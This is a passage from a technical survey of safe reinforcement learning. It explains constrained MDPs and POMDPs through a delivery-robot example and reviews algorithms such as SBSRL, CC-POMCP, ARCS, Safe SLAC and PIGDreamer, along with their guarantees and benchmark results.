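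If the agent knows neither, it must first find a safe policy. One learning algorithm searches for policies with low costs while another puts weight on the constraints with the smallest margins. They stop once the executed policies have stayed far enough below the limits in total, and a random mixture of those policies becomes the safe policy. The agent may break the limits during this phase but not afterwards, so the total violation is bounded by a constant that doesn't depend on $T$.

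The constant can still be very large. In the example with 100 states, the bound on the search phase is around 90 million episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. Stradi and colleagues cite a proof that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can be safe in every episode and still have its average performance approach that of the best safe policy, even in problems with a single state. They also prove that in some problems, any algorithm whose total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$ must lose reward in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ divided by the largest margin any policy can achieve.

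### Continuous systems

A race car's position and speed vary continuously, so a table of states and actions doesn't work. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm that instead learns a model of how the system moves. It draws many possible versions of this model and accepts a policy only if its expected cost stays below a slightly tightened limit in every version. New data then rule out implausible behaviour in the sampled models.

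SBSRL also treats exploration as a constraint. Each policy must pass through enough uncertain situations, as measured under the average model. If the most rewarding policy already does so, the agent runs it. If no safe policy meets this requirement, exploration ends.

Vignola and colleagues prove that every executed policy is safe with high probability when the motion is modeled by a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives both a prediction and its uncertainty). The proof requires enough samples for at least one to be close to the true motion everywhere. This number can grow exponentially with the number of state variables, though they find that far fewer are enough in practice. The final policy is near-optimal only among policies that the agent can reach from its starting policy through a continuous series of safe ones, so the agent may be unable to reach a better policy on the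 far side of an unsafe region.

In simulation, the Gaussian-process version learned to swing up a pendulum, and a pole on a cart, while staying within the limit in every episode across all five random seeds. A baseline that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

The researchers also tested SBSRL on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres, with a cost for the kinetic energy lost in collisions. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and stayed within the cost limit in all three runs, while a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs. This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can learn safely on a real machine. But the car used an ensemble of neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, and it had only one objective.

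### Is a safe starting policy realistic?

SBSRL also needs a starting policy that is safe under every model the agent initially considers possible. Stradi and colleagues argue that such policies are common because many systems have a "do-nothing" option that breaks no constraint. For example, a delivery robot parked at its depot makes no close passes. Parking earns no reward, but it leaves a large margin below the limit on close passes, so the robot can explore more often on its other deliveries.

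Doing nothing isn't always safe, though. A car can't safely stop on a motorway, and a warehouse controller that does nothing may let its queues grow past their limits. With several constraints, a single policy must also satisfy all of them with room to spare.

The assumption is most plausible when learning improves on a controller that already works. Records of that controller may show its constraint cost, and the race car's starting policy similarly came from earlier driving data. Even then, the records must describe current conditions. If a school opens on route C, the robot's "known" cost of 0 is wrong, and the coin toss no longer guarantees that the limit is kept.

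An existing controller may also run close to its limits to save time or money, which leaves little margin for exploration. MA-OPS, the algorithm of Zuo and Stradi, first uses such a controller to search safely for a policy with a larger margin, then learns with that policy as its fallback. If $m_0$ is the initial margin and $m^*$ the largest any policy can achieve, the bound on the total reward lost falls from order $\sqrt{T}/m_0$ to order $\sqrt{T}/m^* + 1/(m_0 m^*)$, omitting other factors. They prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. A robot that knew only route B could discover that C is safer, which would cut the main term of the bound by a factor of three. So far this result covers only a single objective, and CSTRL has no comparable search.

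## Why is a constraint harder to satisfy when the state behind it is hidden?

The methods so far assume that the agent observes its state. If the delivery robot can't see how crowded the courtyard is, it has to choose a route without knowing its cost. The limit still applies to the true cost, but the robot can only plan with the expected cost under its belief about the crowd.

### The constrained POMDP

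A constrained POMDP adds two things to the constrained problem defined earlier: a set of observations, with a probability for each one in each state, and an initial belief. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

$T$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$, and $Z$ the probability of the observation in the new state. The sum predicts where the agent is now, $Z$ favours the states that make the observation likely, and the agent rescales the result to sum to 1. The expected cost of an action, and the constraint, are then

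$$C(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\, C(s,a), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(b_t, a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Rewards work the same way. The belief therefore replaces the state, and the problem becomes fully observed, with beliefs as its states. The difficulty is that there are usually infinitely many beliefs.

A good policy may need the whole history because what the latest observation implies about the hidden state can depend on earlier observations. Suppose a sensor reports whether the courtyard is crowded, is right 80% of the time, and makes independent errors. The robot starts with a belief of 0.5 that the day is crowded. If the sensor reports "clear" twice, the belief falls to about 0.06. If it reports "crowded" and then "clear", the belief returns to 0.5. A policy that uses only the last reading treats the two cases alike, although route B has eight times the expected cost in the second case.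 The belief summarises everything relevant in the history, but the robot can only compute it if it knows $T$ and $Z$.

The costs an agent incurs can also provide information about the hidden state. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2011) point out in *Point-Based Value Iteration for Constrained POMDPs* that policies in this model respond to expected costs, not to incurred ones. If the robot can count close passes as it drives, the count is evidence about the crowd, so the model should include it among the observations.

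### Crowded days and clear days

Suppose half of all days are crowded. On crowded days, route A has a cost of 12 and route B has a cost of 4. On clear days, both have a cost of 0. Route C's cost is always 0. The average costs of A, B and C are still 6, 2 and 0, and with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on energy saving, their scores are still 8.2, 6 and 4.4. The average cost must be at most 3.

With no information, the robot must act the same way on both kinds of day. This is the same problem as in the earlier sections, so the robot takes A a quarter of the time and B otherwise, and scores 6.55.

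With one reading from the 80% sensor, it sees "clear" on half of all days and "crowded" on the other half. Its belief that the day is crowded becomes 0.2 or 0.8:

| Reading | Cost of A | Cost of B | Cost of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear" | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| "Crowded" | 9.6 | 3.2 | 0 |

The robot should spend its allowance where it buys the most. After a "clear" reading, switching from B to A gains 2.2 points for 1.6 extra close passes, or 1.375 points per pass. After a "crowded" reading, the same switch gains only 0.34 per pass, and moving from C to B gains 0.5. So the robot does the following:

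1. After "clear", it always takes A. Averaged over all days, this uses $0.5 \times 2.4 = 1.2$ of the limit.
2. The remaining 1.8 allows an average of 3.6 after "crowded". B costs 3.2, so the robot can add A with probability $0.4/6.4 = 1/16$.
3. The score is $0.5 \times 8.2 + 0.5 \times (6 + 2.2/16) \approx 7.17$.

With full information, the robot takes A on clear days and incurs no cost, so its cost on crowded days can average 6. On crowded days it takes A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. Its overall score is $0.5 \times 8.2 + 0.5 \times 6.55 = 7.375$.

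In all three cases the average cost on crowded days is 6, twice the limit. Clear days have zero cost, so a policy that uses its full allowance must incur all of it on the half of days that are crowded. Information changes when the robot takes each route and raises the score, but it doesn't make crowded days safer.

It also makes the policy depend on how common crowded days are. If they rise to 70% and the robot keeps its no-information policy, the average cost becomes $0.7 \times 6 = 4.2$. The other two policies would also cost 4.2, but a robot that sees the courtyard can at least notice the change. The blind robot has to notice it from its costs. (Once it knows, it should take A on fewer than 4% of days, which lowers the score to about 6.08.)

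### Acting to find out

The sensor is worth about 0.62 points per delivery, and full information is worth 0.825. All of that value comes from the constraint. The crowd doesn't affect speed or energy saving, so without the constraint the robot would take A every day and wouldn't need a sensor.

An action can therefore be worthwhile even if it earns nothing and uses up some of the allowance. Suppose the robot has to drive to the corner to get its reading and makes one close pass on the way, which leaves an average of 2 for the delivery. It still takes A after "clear", which uses 1.2, and after "crowded" it chooses B or C with equal probability. The score is 6.7, so getting the reading is worthwhile even though it uses a third of the allowance.

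Lee, Kim and colleagues (2018) test their planner on a problem of this kind in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. A simulated Mars rover collects rocks, some good and some bad, and can check a rock from a distance. Each check has a cost of 1 and provides only information. The discounted total cost is limited to 1, so a check at the first step uses the whole allowance, and the rover has to decide which checks are worth making.

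### What the hardness results say

Planning in a POMDP is hard even with a known model and no constraint. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews the main results. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers expect such problems to take more than polynomial time. Later work showed that finding a policy within a constant error of the best is also PSPACE-hard. Even finding the best policy that uses only the latest observation is NP-hard.

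These results carry over to constrained POMDPs, because an ordinary POMDP is a constrained one whose limit is too high to matter. One of them is that, over an infinite horizon with discounting, no algorithm can decide in every case whether some policy reaches a given value. If the reward is the negative of a cost, reaching that value means keeping the cost within a limit, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safe policy exists. An approximate answer is still possible, since discounting makes distant steps negligible.

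*Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) cites a proof that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed to learn an unknown model grows at least exponentially with the length of an episode. For example, suppose an agent must open a combination lock by making 30 binary choices, with no feedback until the end. It may have to try about a billion combinations. If it could see after each choice whether it was right, it would fail at most 30 times.

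In both results, the hard cases involve observations that reveal little or nothing about the state. Golowich and colleagues exclude them by requiring that different beliefs lead to noticeably different observations. This is stronger than requiring that the agent can tell any two states apart, because an even mix of one pair of states might still produce the same observations as an even mix of another pair. Under this condition, the agent gradually forgets a wrong initial belief, so a short recent history is enough for near-optimal planning. Some methods that learn from incomplete observations also depend on this forgetting.

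*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) requires only that some rule for guessing the state from the current observation is right with at least a fixed probability, whatever the state is. For the robot's sensor that probability is 0.8. Five wrong guesses in a row then have a probability of about 0.0003, so at least one recent guess was almost certainly right. Which one is unknown, so the planner keeps a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess occurred. This summary is small enough to plan with, even if the belief itself depends on the distant past. Checking whether a sensor meets this condition is also easy, whereas computing the corresponding number for the earlier condition is NP-hard.

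Quasipolynomial running times grow roughly like $n^{\log n}$. For $n = 1000$ that is about $10^{30}$, far less than the $10^{301}$ of $2^n$ but still impractical. Golowich and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption about computational hardness, that no polynomial-time planner exists for their class of problems. Neither paper includes a cost limit.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) prove in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* that a polynomial number of samples is enough for learning if the observations are at least weakly informative, even when there are more states than observations. For constrained problems with a known model, Zaccaria and colleagues cite a planner that approximately meets both goals in time polynomial in the size of the model if the horizon is fixed.

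### Planning with a known model

*Piecewise Linear Dynamic Programming for Constrained POMDPs* (Isom, Meyn and Braatz, 2008) extends dynamic programming, which builds plans backwards from the last step. A plan specifies what to do after each possible observation. Its value in each state is a fixed number, so its value at a belief is a weighted average of those numbers. The method stores the numbers for each plan in two vectors, one for the objective and one for the cost. With the crowded-day value first and the clear-day value second, route A has objective vector (8.2, 8.2) and cost vector (12, 0), and route B has (6, 6) and (4, 0).

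The number of plans grows quickly. With three actions and two possible readings, three plans become $3 \times 3^2 = 27$ one step earlier, then 2,187, then over 14 million. The algorithm therefore prunes any plan that is never the best one allowed. In an ordinary POMDP, the test for this is a linear program. With a constraint, the test must compare a plan only with rivals that meet the limit at the same belief. This requires a mixed-integer program, which is much slower to solve.

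Kim, Lee and colleagues identify two flaws in this method. It finds only policies that never randomise, and it applies the whole limit at every step, although the constraint applies only to the total from the start. For the robot with the 80% sensor, the method would allow A after "clear" (2.4) but not B after "crowded" (3.2), so the robot would have to take C and would score 6.3 instead of 7.17.

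Even when observations are uncertain, an agent may need to randomise deliberately to earn the most reward within a constraint. Kim, Lee and colleagues give an example in which an agent can act only once, at a cost of 1, for an expected reward of 1 at the first step or 0.9 at the second. The discount factor is 0.9, and the limit on expected discounted cost is 0.95. An agent that never randomises would exceed the limit by acting at the first step, so it waits and earns $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. An agent that acts at the first step with probability 0.95 and otherwise never acts earns 0.95. Their algorithm allows such policies and plans only for a sample of beliefs, each paired with an amount of cost that the agent may still incur.

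Linear programming handles randomisation directly. *Approximate Linear Programming for Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Poupart, Malhotra and colleagues, 2015) uses an occupancy measure over beliefs instead of states. The robot example has two beliefs and three routes, so the program has six variables. The solution puts 0.5 on route A after "clear", about 0.469 on route B after "crowded" and 0.031 on route A after "crowded", which is the policy we found above.

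Most problems have too many beliefs to list, so Poupart and colleagues pick a finite set and replace any other belief with a weighted average of those in the set. This makes the program too optimistic. If the set contained only the two certainties, a belief of 0.5 would become an even mix of "surely crowded" and "surely clear", as if the robot were about to learn the truth. The program would value the no-information problem at 7.375 instead of 6.55. The result is always an upper bound on the best score, but the policy's true cost can be above or below the limit. Poupart and colleagues compute the true cost separately, and if it is too high, they lower the limit in the program until the policy meets the real one.

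This method was compared with that of Kim, Lee and colleagues on nine problems, with about 1,000 seconds for each. On five of them, the older method found no policy that satisfied the constraint. The new method found one on all nine, and on three its score equalled the upper bound, so the policy was optimal.

Both methods need a complete table of probabilities, but CC-POMCP, a planner by Lee and colleagues, needs only a simulator. Before each action, it simulates many possible futures from the current belief and stores the results in a tree that branches on actions and observations. The search favours actions for which the reward minus a Lagrange multiplier times the cost is high, and it updates the multiplier after each simulation. When several actions are almost equally good after this penalty, the planner randomises among them so that the expected cost matches the limit.

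Given ten minutes on the rover problem with 12,544 states, the linear program returned a policy with a cost of 1.20, over the limit of 1. CC-POMCP had a cost of 0.56. With more than seven million states, CC-POMCP still stayed within the limit, while the linear program returned nothing. A simpler tree search that excluded any action with an estimated cost above the limit chose actions almost at random, because early estimates ruled out every action.

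CC-POMCP's guarantee holds only as the amount of search approaches infinity. In the video game Pong, with the state fully visible, its average cost was 25.4, above the limit of 20. *Threshold UCT* (Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier tree searches either struggle to find safe policies or are too cautious. Its algorithm, which so far handles only fully observed problems, estimates the whole trade-off curve between cost and reward throughout the tree. *ConstrainedZero* (2024) searches over beliefs but limits the probability of failure, which it estimates with a neural network.

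One can also reuse planners built for ordinary POMDPs. Kalagarla, Kartik and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Control of Logically Constrained Partially Observable and Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes*, solve a series of unconstrained problems with changing multipliers and return a random mixture of the resulting policies. They use this method to limit the probability of breaking a rule such as "always return to a charging station when the battery is low". A small automaton tracks whether the agent has kept the rule so far, and the automaton's state becomes part of the POMDP's state.

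### A limit that holds only at the start

An agent can meet a constraint exactly and still behave in a way that the constraint's designer would reject. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must drive through one of two tunnels. Tunnel A offers more reward but has rocks with probability 0.5, and driving over them costs 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover gets a reading of whether tunnel A has rocks, which is right 80% of the time, and the cost limit is 5.

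If the reading is "rocky", the expected cost of tunnel A is 8. If it is "not rocky", the expected cost is 2. The average is exactly 5, so the optimal policy enters tunnel A whatever the reading. In half of all runs, the rover enters the tunnel after a "rocky" reading, at an expected cost of 8, even though a safe alternative is available. The constraint allows this because the expected cost is lower in the other half. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

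Replanning doesn't solve this problem. If the rover replans after reading "rocky" and keeps the same limit of 5, it switches to tunnel B, but its original plan relied on the reward from tunnel A. In the experiments on a simplified version of the problem, replanning lowered the average reward from 12 to about 6, while committing to B at the start earned 10. Lee and colleagues propose resetting the limit after each step to the amount the original plan was expected to use from that point on. This makes the plans consistent, but it would raise the rover's limit to 8, and the rover would drive over the rocks.

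Ho and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold after every history $h_t$ that the policy can reach:

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t J_C(\pi \mid b_t) \le d,$$

where $W(h_t)$ is the expected cost of the actions so far and $J_C(\pi \mid b_t)$ the expected cost still to come. A lucky reading can no longer pay for an unlucky one. Randomising between a cheap action and one that is too expensive doesn't help either, since the constraint applies again once the agent has drawn the expensive one. Some optimal policy therefore never randomises, and dynamic programming works again if the planner tracks the remaining allowance alongside the belief.

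The paper's algorithm, ARCS, does this for a single cost. The table compares it with CGCP, an existing planner for the ordinary constraint. A run counts as a violation if its accumulated expected cost exceeds the limit.

| Problem | CGCP violations | CGCP reward | ARCS reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51% | 12.00 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 75% | −1.69 | −5.75 |
| Rock collecting, small | 51% | 10.43 | 6.52 |
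| Rock collecting, medium | 41% | 11.98 | 11.77 |
| Rock collecting, large | 36% | 10.78 | 6.61 |
| Full tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 1.03 |

ARCS had no violations. CGCP is not designed to avoid them, so the comparison is between two definitions of the constraint. It still shows that violations are common, and that preventing them can reduce the reward only slightly or by over a third. ARCS is also slower on larger problems and may never finish on some.

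For the delivery robot, the recursive constraint has an odd effect:

| Sensor accuracy | Score, average limit | Score, recursive limit | Crowded-day cost, recursive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sensor | 6.55 | 6.00 | 4 |
| 75% | 7.10 | 7.10 | 6 |
| 80% | 7.17 | 6.30 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 7.375 | 6.30 | 0 |

With a 75% sensor, B has an expected cost of exactly 3 after a "crowded" reading, so the robot may take it. With an 80% sensor, the expected cost is 3.2, and the robot must take C. A better sensor lowers the score because it reveals risks that the robot then has to avoid. People on the street benefit, but a designer who cares mainly about the score has a reason to prefer the worse sensor.

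Which constraint is appropriate depends partly on how often the task is repeated. The robot delivers every day, so its clear days offset its crowded ones. But the rover may have only one mission, so there may be no other runs to offset its damage.

### Several objectives at each belief

Poupart and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both maximise one reward and put limits on everything else, although constrained-POMDP papers often call their problems multi-objective. If the user's preference is fixed in advance, a weighted sum of the objectives can serve as that one reward, and all the planners above apply. For a given preference and multiplier, each plan has a single value at each belief, so the planner can keep the plan with the highest value there.

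Without a fixed preference among the objectives, each plan's value is a vector. At a belief of 0.2, speed, energy saving and cost are (9, 7, 2.4) for A, (6, 6, 0.8) for B and (2, 8, 0) for C. Each plan is better than each of the others on at least one of the three, so the planner has to keep them all. It can discard a plan only if, at every belief, another plan or a mixture of plans does at least as well on every objective at no greater cost. Each extra objective makes this less likely, so dynamic programming, which relies on pruning to stay manageable, tends to discard fewer plans.

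The value of information now also depends on the user's preference. With no information, the corners of the robot's safe Pareto front are (6.75, 6.25), (5.5, 7.5) and (2, 8). Full information moves the first two to (7.875, 6.625) and (7.25, 7.25) but leaves the third unchanged. A user who puts less than 1/8 of the weight on speed always prefers route C, so a sensor doesn't help them. A planner that serves every user must therefore keep some plans that use the sensor before choosing a route and some that don't.

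Ranking the objectives avoids the need for weights, but it works poorly when the robot has to act on beliefs. Suppose the robot puts safety strictly first and speed second. If it is certain that the day is clear, all routes have a cost of 0 and it takes A. If it believes there is a 0.001 probability that the day is crowded, A has an expected cost of 0.012, so it switches to C and its speed falls from 9 to 2. With a noisy sensor, that probability never reaches zero, so the robot never takes A.

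A less extreme rule treats any expected cost up to 3 as safe enough. The robot then takes A up to a belief of 0.25, B up to 0.75 and C above that, but its speed still drops suddenly at 0.25 and 0.75. In an ordinary POMDP, the best value is a convex function of the belief, so free information never hurts and planners can represent the value with a set of flat surfaces. A function with these drops isn't convex, so a lexicographic planner can't reuse that representation for the second objective. Its agent can also end up slower with a better sensor, as the robot can under the recursive limit.

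## Which methods learn to respect constraints from incomplete observations?

The delivery robot can use Bayes' rule to compute a belief about the courtyard only if it knows how crowds come and go and how often its sensor is wrong. An agent that still has to learn these probabilities can't compute its belief exactly. Zaccaria and colleagues' agent instead acts on a fixed number of recent observations and actions. They give what they believe are the first bounds on both lost reward and constraint violation after a finite amount of learning in this setting. Other methods train neural networks to summarise the history, or use a partial model of the environment to block dangerous actions.

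### A window in place of the state

With a window of length $l$, the agent acts on its last $l+1$ observations and the $l$ actions between them:

$$g_t = (o_{t-l}, a_{t-l}, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Treating each window as a state gives an ordinary constrained problem with finitely many states, but two different pasts can end in the same window and still imply different probabilities for the hidden state. Zaccaria and colleagues build an approximate model by assigning each window the belief the agent would have if the episode had begun at the start of the window, then averaging the rewards, costs and transitions over that belief.

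How wrong it can be depends on how fast the agent forgets a mistaken belief. The filter stability assumption says that if two agents with different histories $h$ and $h'$ take the same action $a$ and receive the same observation $o$, their beliefs move closer together by at least a fixed factor:

$$\lVert b^{h,a,o} - b^{h',a,o} \rVert \le (1-\kappa)\, \lVert b^{h} - b^{h'} \rVert, \qquad 0 < \kappa < 1.$$

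The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. With only two hidden states, "crowded" and "clear", it's the absolute difference between the two probabilities of "crowded".

Suppose the robot waits at the corner and gets a reading every minute from its 80% sensor. The courtyard stays as it is from one minute to the next with probability 0.7. Two robots with different past readings have beliefs of 0.04 and 0.10 that it is crowded. If both read "crowded" a minute later, their beliefs become 0.65 and 0.67, so the gap shrinks from 0.06 to about 0.02. In this example, $\kappa$ is at least 0.55.

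If the courtyard stays as it is with probability 0.9, the same reading moves the beliefs to 0.38 and 0.47, and the gap between them grows. The assumption then fails, because it has to hold after every observation. The results extend to a weaker version in which the gap only has to shrink over several steps, and this slower crowd satisfies it. But if the crowd never changes while the robot waits, an old reading is as informative as a new one, so any window discards useful evidence.

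Under the assumption, a policy's expected total cost in the window model differs from its true expected total cost by at most

$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and each step's cost lies between 0 and 1. The same bound applies to the reward. The factor $(1-\kappa)^l$ is what remains of a wrong belief after $l$ shared steps. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how many steps can contribute an error, and the other reflects how much future reward or cost a wrong prediction can affect.

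The agent must therefore aim below its limit $d$, because a policy whose cost in the window model is exactly $d$ could have a real cost as high as $d + \delta(l)$. Tightening the limit in the model to $d - \delta(l)$ ensures that every policy that meets it also meets the real limit. This only works if some policy has a real cost more than $2\delta(l)$ below $d$. One $\delta(l)$ covers the tightening, and the other is needed because the model may overestimate that policy's cost.

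### The price of the guarantee

With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $200 \times 0.5^l$, which first falls below 0.1 at a window length of $l = 11$, where it is 0.098. With 5 possible observations and 4 actions, there are $5^{12} \times 4^{11} \approx 10^{15}$ such windows. A table with one eight-byte number for each window and action would fill about 33 petabytes. Each further step makes the table 20 times as large and only halves the error.

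Faster forgetting makes the error bound much smaller. At $\kappa = 0.9$, a window of length 4 gives a bound of 0.02, with about 840,000 windows. At $\kappa = 0.5$, the same window length gives a bound of 12.5, which is useless because the total discounted cost can never exceed 10.

The learning algorithm is a Lagrangian method with a cap on the multiplier, and the Slater condition keeps this cap finite. In each iteration, the algorithm estimates the long-run value of every action in every window, where value is reward minus the multiplier times cost. It then multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of a small multiple of that value and rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

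The bounds on lost reward and violation each combine the window error, the error in the estimated values, and a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ over $K$ iterations. Extra training can't remove the window error, and it can't fully remove the estimation error, because the data come from the real process, in which a window isn't a true state. For one standard estimation method, Zaccaria and colleagues calculate that the number of interactions needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the remaining error grows roughly like $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ takes about 16 times as many. This calculation also assumes that the agent keeps exploring enough, which the algorithm doesn't ensure.

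The guarantee covers only the average over all the policies in training, so the alternating costs 6, 0, 6, 0 from the earlier comparison of guarantees would satisfy a limit of 3. The theorem does not establish whether the final policy is safe.

### The gridworld results

Zaccaria and colleagues test the algorithm on a 7-by-7 grid. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step once it reaches the goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. It sees only one of five labels, such as "near-hazard" or "edge", and 10% of the time the label is random. The limit on the discounted total cost is about 0.692.

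For reference, they first compute what a planner that knows the model can achieve:

| Agent sees its position? | Limit applied? | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | 3.426 | 0.684 |
| No | No | 3.898 | 1.302 |
| Yes | Yes | 4.162 | 0.692 |

Under the cost limit, the agent earns about 18% less reward when it can't observe its position. Removing the limit raises the partially observing agent's reward by 14%, but its cost is then nearly twice the allowed amount. The constrained policy is also more cautious under partial observation. From some unsafe cells it heads for the edge of the grid, whereas the policy with full observation uses the central corridor.

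The learner did worse than the planner. After 10,000 iterations, the average over its policies was:

| Window length | Reward | Cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.599 | 1.374 | 0.682 |
| 1 | 1.885 | 1.233 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 2.750 | 1.023 | 0.331 |
| 3 | 3.175 | 0.991 | 0.299 |
| 4 | 3.329 | 0.929 | 0.237 |

Memory improves both reward and cost. But even with the longest window, the average cost was 34% over the limit and the reward was slightly lower than the safe planner's. These runs used exact values for each policy in the window model, which a real learner wouldn't have, and they didn't tighten the limit because $\kappa$ was unknown. In a separate test with a window of length 3, tightening the limit lowered the real cost but also reduced the reward somewhat.

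The theorem's step sizes lowered the violation further. However, with 1,000 iterations, the prescribed step size for the policy is roughly 400 to 3,000 times smaller than the one in the main experiments, so the reward improved much more slowly.

Although the agent doesn't see its position, it receives the true cost after every step of training. The window leaves out these costs, even though a cost of 1 in the gridworld proves that the agent was in an unsafe cell, while the label "unsafe" can be wrong. Adding past costs to the window would use this evidence, but the agent would then need the cost signal after training too.

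### Learning what to remember from images

A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, so no table can list every possible image, let alone every window of images. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) replaces the window with a latent state, a list of 232 numbers that a neural network updates after each image. Its algorithm, Safe SLAC, extends an earlier algorithm without constraints.

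The network infers the latent state from the new image, the last action and the previous latent state. Training favours latent states that make the image, the reward and the cost easy to predict. It also penalises the difference between the latent state the network predicts before the image arrives and the one it infers afterwards. Information about a hazard that has left the camera's view should therefore stay in the latent state if it helps to predict later costs. Unlike a belief, though, a latent state is not guaranteed to keep all the relevant information.

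The policy acts on the latent state. Two other networks, called critics, estimate the future reward and future cost of each action, and a Lagrange multiplier sets the weight of cost relative to reward. Hogewind and colleagues adjust the multiplier by comparing the limit with the total cost the agent actually incurs in each training episode. An easy alternative is to use the cost critic's estimates, but they found these so biased that the agent couldn't learn a safe policy.

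Safe SLAC was tested on six simulated tasks from Safety Gym, in which a robot has to reach a goal or push a box to it while avoiding hazards. The cost limit is 25 per episode. Safe SLAC ended with safe policies on all but one task, and on several tasks it earned more reward than LAMBDA, another method that learns from images. LAMBDA plans for the worst of many sampled models and leaves part of the allowed cost unused. On one navigation task, training took about 10 hours for Safe SLAC and over 13 for LAMBDA.

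The exception was a four-legged robot, whose average cost ended slightly above the limit. Tripling the multiplier's learning rate made the robot considerably safer but lowered its reward. This is a drawback for users who want a dependable limit, because someone has to notice the violation and find a better setting.

In the box-pushing task, the policy was safe but earned little more reward than at the start of training, and far less than older algorithms with direct sensor readings. While the robot pushes the box, the box blocks its camera, so it has to rely entirely on its latent state, which can't recover a hazard the camera never saw.

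On another task, Hogewind and colleagues compared a policy that received the latent state with one that received a short window of recent images and actions. Both learned to act safely, but the one with the latent state earned more reward. The comparison covers only one task and one window length, but it suggests that a learned summary can be more useful than a complete record of the last few steps.

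None of this makes training itself safe. Safe SLAC begins with 60,000 steps of random actions and corrects violations only after they have happened.

### Extra information during training

During training, *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses privileged information from the simulator, which records where every hazard is, even when the simulated camera doesn't show it. After training, the robot has only its camera.

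The most obvious way to use it is to train a teacher that sees everything and have a student copy its actions. In the delivery robot example, this can break the cost limit. A teacher that sees the courtyard follows the earlier full-information policy, which takes A on clear days and, on crowded days, takes A a quarter of the time and B otherwise. Its average cost is exactly 3. A student that can't see the courtyard can at best copy the teacher's overall frequencies, 62.5% for A and 37.5% for B. It earns the same score as the teacher, 7.375, but it mixes the routes in the same way on crowded and clear days. Both routes cost 0 on clear days, while on crowded days A costs 12 and B costs 4, so over all days A averages 6 and B averages 2. The student's average cost is therefore $0.625 \times 6 + 0.375 \times 2 = 4.5$. The student also never learns to drive to the corner and look, because its teacher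 had no need to.

PIGDreamer trains the policy on camera images from the start and uses the extra information elsewhere. It learns two world models, which are neural networks that simulate how the surroundings respond to actions. One learns from images and the other from privileged information, such as the positions of the hazards and the robot's velocity. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The image model learns to bring its latent state close to a better-informed one, which a separate network computes from the image and the privileged information together.
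2. From recorded situations, the policy picks actions using only the image model's latent state, and both models simulate the same actions for 15 steps.
3. The networks that predict rewards and costs, and the critics that estimate long-run totals, use the privileged information to judge these simulated episodes.
4. The policy improves on these judgements, with a Lagrangian penalty for costs above the limit.

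After training, only the image model and the policy remain in use.

Huang and colleagues compare PIGDreamer with SafeDreamer, a similar method without privileged information, on three tasks with simulated ants and a humanoid. PIGDreamer's average reward was 10.68, compared with 4.52 for SafeDreamer, but its training took 28% longer. Two other methods with privileged information averaged 3.27 and 3.38. A student that copied a teacher had an average reward of 1.08 and an average cost of 11.87.

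The extra information increased reward but did not improve safety. The average cost was 4.59 with it and 4.24 without it. Most of the gain in reward came from the task in which an ant avoids hazards, where the reward rose from 2.54 to 14.18. In the humanoid task, both methods had a cost of more than 10.

It is harder to tell whether PIGDreamer meets its limits on Safety-Gymnasium, the other benchmark. Huang and colleagues write that it does and that its cost is close to zero. But they report two sets of average costs for the same tasks, under a limit of 2:

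| Task | Compared with methods that learn no world model | Compared with the copied teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Car reaches goals | 4.2 | 0.93 |
| Point robot presses buttons | 12.5 | 2.01 |
| Point robot pushes a box | 0.4 | 1.15 |
| Race car reaches goals | 6.8 | 1.17 |

In the first set, PIGDreamer exceeds the limit on three of the four tasks, and on one of them by a factor of six. In the second, it does so only on the button task, and by just 0.01. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the claim that PIGDreamer meets its limits needs an independent check.

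The box-pushing results are more encouraging. PIGDreamer earned a reward of about 16 with a cost below the limit in both sets, while Safe SLAC made little progress on the task. Some of this advantage may come from PIGDreamer's newer world model. In tests that removed one part at a time, most of the benefit came from step 1. With privileged predictors and critics alone, the policy did only slightly better than one trained without extra information.

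In the button task, PIGDreamer did no better than SafeDreamer. An agent with permanent access to the privileged information did no better either. The objects in this task move, and the privileged information Huang and colleagues chose apparently didn't help with that.

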